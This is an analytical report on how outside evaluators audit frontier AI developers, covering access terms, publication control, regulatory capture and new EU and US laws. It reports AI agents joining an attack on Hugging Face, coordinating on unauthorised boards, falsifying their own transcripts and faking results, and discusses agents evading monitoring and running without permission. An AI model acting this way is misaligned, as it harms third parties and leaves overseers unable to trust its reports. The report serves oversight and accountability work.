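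OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, since someone who plans to join a rival next month, for instance, should not read OpenAI's training records. But OpenAI could also cite confidentiality to exclude someone who has criticised it in public. Transluce could guard against this by asking for a written reason for each rejection and publishing the number of rejections.

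Conflict checks should also establish whether an evaluator hopes for money or a job from OpenAI. The public needs to know this, whereas OpenAI mainly needs to know whether the evaluator might leak its secrets. Disclosure can deal with existing interests, and cooling-off periods can deal with future jobs, but neither stops the evaluating organisation from hoping for another contract. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating the next assessment while it writes about the pilot.

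Transluce first raises disagreements with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also approach the committee directly if it needs to. This protects Transluce because the manager who refused a request does not make the final decision. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. An arbitrator chosen jointly by both sides would be more independent, and could settle most access disputes without publishing any secrets.

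### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx objected that, under the OpenAI agreements, only two of the four evaluators appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Internal messages can show how staff saw a decision before anyone wrote the official explanation. If a safety document states that staff investigated a warning and found no problem, an evaluator who reads only that document has no reason to ask how long they had or whether anyone disagreed. The messages might show that they had two hours, or that the person who raised the warning still disagreed.

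Interviews could partly replace the messages, but OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may interview. If someone else approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a routine technical explanation would probably not mind this, but one who thinks a manager has hidden a problem might say nothing, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked with outside evaluators. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address this directly.

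OpenAI has reason to supervise evaluators' conversations with engineers, who may accidentally reveal trade secrets. It could instead give engineers a list of forbidden subjects and train evaluators to stop an interview that strays into one. This would protect most secrets without letting managers know who spoke.

The agreements also leave out a central part of auditing. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might show that a monitor can detect subversion without anyone checking whether staff respond to its alerts as OpenAI's policy requires. METR's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, covers the company's practices as well as its models.

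In reply to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

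The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and a narrow study can be thorough within its limits. But the lack of standards is a weaker excuse for agreements that fall short of Altman's promise, because he did not need an industry standard to know what OpenAI's employees can read or whom they can talk to. Anthropic had also offered METR access much closer to an employee's a month earlier, which suggests that the practical obstacles were manageable. thezvi similarly welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but denies that OpenAI has met the pledge.

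### METR's proposal and the work it was given

METR's proposal for alignment assessments, published in October, gives a more specific standard than "employee-like". It explains how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and how to check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR published it alongside two related proposals, on whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm and on how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

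The approach grew out of METR's earlier work on incidents. In May 2026, METR documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, including faking results and trying to hide what they had done. After the attack on Hugging Face, it called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations into the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two main parts.

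In the first part, investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. In the second part, investigators would look for causes in training and deployment. METR wanted permission to run the models involved and to analyse the training data in both parts.

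Running the models can help investigators tell an accident from a tendency. Suppose an agent breaks into a server during a test. Investigators could recreate the situation 100 times and change one condition at a time, such as the wording of the task or the chance of getting caught. If the agent attacks in two runs out of 100, and only when the instructions are ambiguous, the developer's instructions may be at fault. If it attacks in 60 and refrains only when there are signs of monitoring, the problem is much more serious. Investigators could then repeat the experiment on earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared.

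OpenAI's agreement gives METR several of these tools for one training run. METR can sample checkpoints, read monitoring records and run its own experiments, so it may be able to tell whether misbehaviour declined during that run or only became harder for OpenAI's monitors to detect. This is much of what METR wanted to know about suppressed evidence.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Starting with the largest run is sensible because it may produce OpenAI's most capable model. But a survey could also include incidents with other models and problems that appear only when agents work together in internal use. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit in November that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro. A study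 of one run could not establish how many of those incidents had a common cause.

METR also wanted evaluators to see training code and simulation tools, as an employee would. Without the training code, an evaluator may see that a model started to cheat at a certain checkpoint but not know which change to the rewards came before it.

### Lessons from resident inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly places resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Both systems are much older than embedded AI evaluation, and both have had to deal with regulatory capture, in which overseers begin to serve the interests of the company they oversee.

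Capture can happen without bribery. Resident examiners see the company's staff every day, rely on them for explanations and come to understand the pressures they face. A harsh finding then means trouble for people the examiners know and may like. Examiners may also get used to a bad practice that would alarm a newcomer. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis, and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. One supervisor told him that capture had set in within three weeks, so even a six-week pilot may be long enough for it to start.

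A job offer can make the problem worse. In 2004, a US Senate subcommittee reported that the government's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, then taken a senior job there soon after retiring. In response, Congress barred senior examiners, for one year after leaving their agency, from working for a bank they had recently supervised.

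Rotation is the usual way to keep inspectors from becoming too familiar with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. A new inspector has fewer friendships to protect and may question things that the previous one had stopped noticing. The old inspector also has a good reason not to ignore problems, knowing that a successor will soon read the same records.

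An evaluator loses knowledge when its staff rotate, and this is a bigger problem for a small evaluator than for a regulator with hundreds of inspectors. METR could stagger the changes by replacing two of its six people at Anthropic every eight months. Nobody would then stay longer than two years, and four of the six would always have at least eight months' experience. A seven-year stay would be far too long in AI because the systems and the staff change so quickly.

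An on-site inspector also needs the skill to recognise a warning. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's steel lid. Resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not realised how serious it was. Embedded AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake, since nobody yet knows which oddities in a training run are important. Short visits by outside specialists with no ties to the company's staff would help.

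The small size of METR's team is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab, whereas large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so he may favour more checking, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point about volume. METR can partly solve the problem by studying a few questions well, as long as nobody presents the result as an audit of the whole company.

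The biggest difference between nuclear resident inspectors and METR is legal power. US regulations require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to ordinary security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspector works for the regulator, and the plant's owner cannot end the arrangement after a bad report. METR has something close to employee-like access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. Rotating METR's staff would make them less likely to go easy on Anthropic out of friendship, but Anthropic could still choose not to invite METR back.

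## Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator can choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions but still have little control over what the public reads. Suppose it finds that a developer's monitor misses a fifth of the dangerous actions it should catch, and the developer deletes that figure from the report as confidential. Readers then learn only that independent experts tested the monitor, and they may trust it more than if nobody had.

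A contract can give the developer several kinds of control over a report:

| Developer's right | What the developer can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | Read the report before publication | It publishes its own version of events first |
| Comment | Suggest changes, which the evaluator may refuse | The evaluator softens its wording to stay on good terms |
| Redaction of secrets | Remove confidential information | Evidence disappears along with the secrets |
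| Approval of the text | Withhold consent until it accepts the whole report | It blocks or weakens conclusions it dislikes |
| Ban on publication | Keep a subject, or the entire report, private | The public never hears about a serious finding |

Even a very independent evaluator benefits from letting the developer read and comment on a report before publication. The developer can fix a security hole before criminals read about it, and its engineers may notice factual errors. Requiring the developer's approval of the whole text, which METR accepted for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, is much harder to defend. Redactions are enough to protect a company's secrets, but approval also lets the company object to the evaluator's conclusions.

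### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the outside investigation's findings and describes in unusual detail how the investigators produced them.

On 29 July the three investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and requested the question of whether the hacking benchmark had contributed.

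A developer can keep a finding out of a report without redacting it if the agreed scope stops evaluators from looking for it. The agreement here left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had recommended studying all three after an incident of this kind. The agreement also left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

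The planned two days on site became six largely because the investigators kept pointing out gaps in their data:

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | They understood the attack better, but their transcripts covered only a minority of it |
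| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board |

After the first visit, METR proposed a much broader set of data but offered to publish with what it had, provided it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting the broader set would have taken much longer. METR then searched its transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a fuller set.

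The late transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed output that the recorded command had never produced. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. The cases they found were small tests, but a report based on the second visit would have omitted a problem that affects how far anyone can trust the transcripts.

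METR could not force OpenAI to provide the missing data, but it could tell readers its data were incomplete. This probably gave OpenAI a good reason to provide more, because a report full of warnings about missing evidence would have reassured few people.

The investigators' reliance on AI agents caused a different problem. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

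GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no case in which the model lied about the evidence, but could not rule this out. Using another company's model as a check would have been useful, although OpenAI would probably have objected to showing its transcripts to a competitor's model.

### What OpenAI removed and what METR softened

OpenAI responded to drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. It had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

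Some of the redactions seem harmless, such as part of an agent's name, but others removed useful evidence. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed information about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, which anyone trying to explain the attack would want to know. METR marked this omission in the text, so readers at least know about it.

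METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they could not, METR could still warn readers in a statement at the top of the report that important information was missing. The published statement says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a good safeguard, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important.

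METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A change of emphasis can affect readers as much as a redaction, and they are less likely to notice it because it leaves no gap in the text.

METR's investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their main conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness. Nothing suggests that OpenAI threatened them. But an evaluator may find this pressure harder to resist than the hope of a fee, because it can sincerely believe that softening a report to keep future investigations possible serves the public.

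OpenAI, which had read METR's drafts and used some of the findings, published its own report on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen that report and did not check its claims.

### METR's other agreements

METR has worked under quite different terms elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of a test that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI in summer 2026. The table also includes METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

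| Work | What the public received | Developer's control | What readers could learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Anthropic's report and METR's review | Anthropic redacted its own report, but METR saw the full text | METR's opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | METR's report | Each company approved the release of its own non-public facts, but not the report | A general statement, and notes on redactions METR considered highly relevant |
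| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Nothing that METR and Redwood could disclose independently |

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly do this on a small scale but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public facts that METR could release. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report. It did not ask them to approve the draft, but it made minor changes in response to their comments.

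This gave METR more control over its text than it had in the Hugging Face investigation. But each company could leave silently at any time before approving the release of any facts. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Announcing the participants before the work starts would be a simple improvement.

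METR also contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is good practice if the evaluator is equally strict about flattering ones. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers or legislators might have found them especially useful.

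The sabotage review handled redactions best, because METR could compare the hidden text with the public version. For example, Anthropic's argument relied partly on its newer models being similar to earlier ones, and Anthropic told METR how much the computing power behind them had grown. METR could take this figure into account, although the public could not check it. METR's questions also helped Anthropic discover an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

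METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But it reviewed Anthropic's argument and did not build its own, and it had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. METR's terms would not have protected it against a company trying to mislead it.

Of the three sets of terms, those for the monitoring test served the public least well. Some secrecy was justified because the full report described ways for agents to escape OpenAI's monitoring, but that does not explain why METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed something. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

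### The October negotiations

In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, in private, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

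Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But for new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

A new evaluator may well misunderstand a developer's systems, but the developer's right to comment would be enough to correct any mistakes. Requiring the developer's approval also puts the tightest control on the evaluators with the least bargaining power. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, could be in this position, although Anthropic said in September that it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

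OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Later that month, METR and Redwood revealed that the monitoring test had not followed this practice.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business and do not necessarily give a company control over an evaluator's conclusions. But a developer's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about risk, and a person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not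 anyone says so.

### What Apollo and Transluce may publish

In November, OpenAI gave Apollo Research and Transluce more freedom to publish than it had reportedly wanted to in early October. Both can describe the conditions of their work and explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

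Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims it is examining. Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, let OpenAI ask for the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is valuable, but an unfavourable finding can also contain confidential details, and the agreement would then depend on OpenAI being honest about why it wants a redaction.

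Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal confirmation that the statement is true. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds. If it can't see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. Requiring an attestation protects readers from an employee's honest mistake and makes OpenAI formally responsible for the answer. But the request would reveal to OpenAI what Apollo had heard. If only three approved employees knew about the monitor, managers could easily guess who had mentioned it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having someone outside the engineer's chain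 of management handle the request.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on results about internal models is the more serious restriction. If it had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, METR could have published very little, because an internal model ran about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI allowed METR to describe that model's behaviour in August, which shows that an evaluator can do this without revealing every detail of the design.

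The ban may do less damage to Transluce's current project, which examines OpenAI's alignment tests. If a test misses deception in a public model, Transluce can report the weakness using that example. But if the test fails only on a more capable internal model, the committee will hear about it and the public will not. The committee may be able to make OpenAI fix the problem, but it would be more useful to outsiders if it had to say publicly whether the full report contained a serious finding that the public version left out.

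### The dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator with excellent publication terms can still miss a problem if the developer's employees are afraid to mention it. In early October, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

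In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

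Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said the remaining staff would learn from the dismissals that raising concerns or working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

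OpenAI gave a very different account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it would still bring in outside evaluators. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

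Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. An employee who leaks secrets can also believe he is acting for safety.

Whoever is right, other employees who do not know what Korbak said wrong cannot know what they may safely say to METR, so the cautious choice is to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, with examples of what staff may and may not share. It would not need to discuss the individual cases to do this.

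In November, all three criticised the terms for embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, they argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalled that during his last week, evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Sam Altman had already promised them employee-like access. When he asked colleagues why they had to negotiate, nobody had a good answer.

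### Which protections would help

Disclosing redactions is the easiest protection to adopt. An evaluator should be able to mark every redaction, give a general reason for it and say whether the missing text affects the conclusions, without the developer's agreement. The evaluator could also publish the number of redactions it contested. This reveals no secrets, and the Hugging Face report shows that a developer can accept much of it. Disclosure is less effective when an evaluator avoids contesting redactions because it wants to be invited back.

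A second evaluator with full access and the same duty of confidentiality would help with that problem by comparing the private and public versions and publishing a short opinion on whether the redactions mislead readers. METR did something similar for Anthropic's sabotage report. Developers would have to trust one more organisation with their secrets, though they could limit the risk by having the second evaluator work on their premises. This evaluator should not depend on the same developer for its own work, which rules out many obvious candidates.

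Fixed time limits would stop a developer from delaying a report until people lose interest. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took five days to answer the 7 August draft, one day for the 19 August draft and three for the next version. A two-week limit therefore looks manageable, even for a complicated report. Findings about unfixed security holes may need to be withheld for longer, but the evaluator could publish the rest in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists publication and disclosure periods among its protocols, so the company seems to accept time limits in principle.

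Protection from retaliation has to cover evaluators as well as employees, and evaluators asked for it in their September open letter. A contract could forbid a developer from ending an evaluation because of its findings, but proving why a developer had not offered another evaluation would be much harder. METR's footnote shows that evaluators can hold back even without a threat, so guaranteed access to several future models would probably help more than a ban on punishment.

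The contract could protect employees who follow the published rules on talking to evaluators. Before dismissing an evaluator's main contact, a developer could also be required to give written reasons to an independent person, who could examine the evidence in confidence. A company could still dismiss someone who had leaked its secrets, and the remaining staff would have better reason to believe that the leak was the reason for the dismissal.

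## What laws and public bodies require

A law, unlike a contract, can give an evaluator rights that the developer cannot refuse, but very few laws yet do this for AI. The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who can demand access | Who may run or alter the model | Who chooses the evaluator | Independence required | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
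| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission or its experts, as its decision specifies | The Commission | Independence from every AI provider, and a declaration of interests | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories promise access | The outside evaluator | The developer | Independence from the developer, with detailed rules still to come | Closer attention from the Commission |
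| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor, for "materials" | The law gives outsiders no such right | The developer | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whatever the contract allows | The developer, if it wants an audit | Freedom from the developer's control, and no job talks during the audit | Nothing |
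| White House Accord | Nobody | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | "Independent", without a definition | Nothing |
| British and American government institutes | Nobody | The institute, as far as the developer agrees | The government | Ordinary rules for public employees | Nothing |

### The EU's power to demand a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is not enough. The Office can also investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

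Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, permission to inspect and modify the state of the system during a test, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), shortly after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

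The list of possible kinds of access does not mention fine-tuning. An evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the model, but the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission plans to fine-tune the model, it should therefore say so in its decision, so that the developer cannot later object that this goes beyond the request.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the test questions and keeps managers from learning what the evaluators are looking for. But logs also help catch thieves, and the regulation allows the Commission to have them disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

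The European Commission may carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose them through an open call, draw them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Its rules for that panel require members to be independent of every AI provider and provide for the Commission to pay them. Having a public body both choose and pay the evaluator is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

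When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so the Commission would have to consider those agreements when assessing them. The regulation does not state that such a contract disqualifies an expert. Reading it strictly would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, but otherwise the Commission could accept a group that hopes to win its next contract from the company it is testing.

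Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. An objection can succeed only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to court, and by then it may have replaced the model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points to an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping the model off the market.

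These powers let the Commission investigate, but they do not require it to test every new model before release, and Article 92 does not require it to publish what it finds. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside it. Such a model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Even so, the powers improve the Commission's position, because it can now set a deadline for access. It had to negotiate for access to Claude Mythos. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model in April 2026 and that the Commission confirmed an access agreement only on 1 June.

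### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, commits them to doing so. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, both the developer's own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks. Independent evaluators are not required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the Code's full process, or if the developer started looking early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

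Under the first exception, the developer decides whether its new model is similarly safe, a judgement that an outside evaluator might have disputed. Suppose a company releases a small update that scores the same as the previous model on every safety test, but the extra training has taught the updated model to recognise those tests. The company could sincerely call it similarly safe and skip the outside evaluation that might have found the difference.

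The second exception depends on the terms the developer offers evaluators. SecureBio had only four days to test Astra, and another group might reasonably have turned down the work. A developer that offers four days and strict limits on publication could truthfully report that no suitable evaluator accepted. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms of the call for evaluators as well as its result.

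The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, good security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The AI Office is working with experts on more detailed requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants. Those requirements could settle whether free tokens, a joint venture or the hope of a second contract should disqualify an evaluator. They would not resolve the uncertainty about access that Charnock and colleagues tried to reduce with their Access Levels.

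### Illinois and the annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The details below come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the text passed by the bill's first chamber. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law has the same revenue threshold, starting date for audits and maximum penalties.

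The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework.

This fills a gap in OpenAI's embedded assessments, none of which checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But the auditor mostly measures the developer against a standard the developer wrote. If a developer's framework requires only one basic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the developer complies by running that test properly. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which gives it some room to report that the framework looks weak.

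The bill gives the auditor access to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The bill does not mention running the model. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor could therefore read that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous actions but have no right to test the monitor.

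The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The bill does not define "financial interest", but Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would probably count as one in the ordinary sense of the term. The rules do not address the auditor's incentive to win repeat business, and a company may replace a strict auditor every year.

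The publication rules are better than those in several of METR's contracts. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy with appropriate redactions. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. The report must also disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. It is less clear how much the state will see, because one clause gives the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", while another keeps any unredacted copy in the state's possession out of public records.

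Employees who work on serious risks are protected if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger. The list does not include the outside auditor, so an engineer who told the auditor about a hidden problem would need some other protection. This could make staff cautious for the same reasons as at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

A company that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least $1 million, so the first penalty could cost less than a good audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the penalty would.

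### California's rules for auditors

California has regulated auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed two laws that work in different ways.

SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by the start of 2028, how an auditor can gain official approval as an "independent verification organization" and how it can lose that approval. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The auditor may accept market-rate payment from that company if the fee does not depend on the result. It can lose its approval for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

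Under the law, developers do not have to hire such an organisation to release a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework. Developers do have one legal reason to use it, which is that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could encourage more audits, but companies preparing for a lawsuit will want favourable results.

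AB 1405 requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct through the register. The responsible agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

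A registered auditor may not seek a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from joining the company for 12 months after finishing. The digest of the final law mentions only the period of the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is over. The law also forbids an audit by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover an obvious case.

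California's register may remove auditors who are incompetent or plainly dishonest, but if Gujarat's experience is a guide, it will do much less to stop competent auditors from favoring clients they want to keep.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

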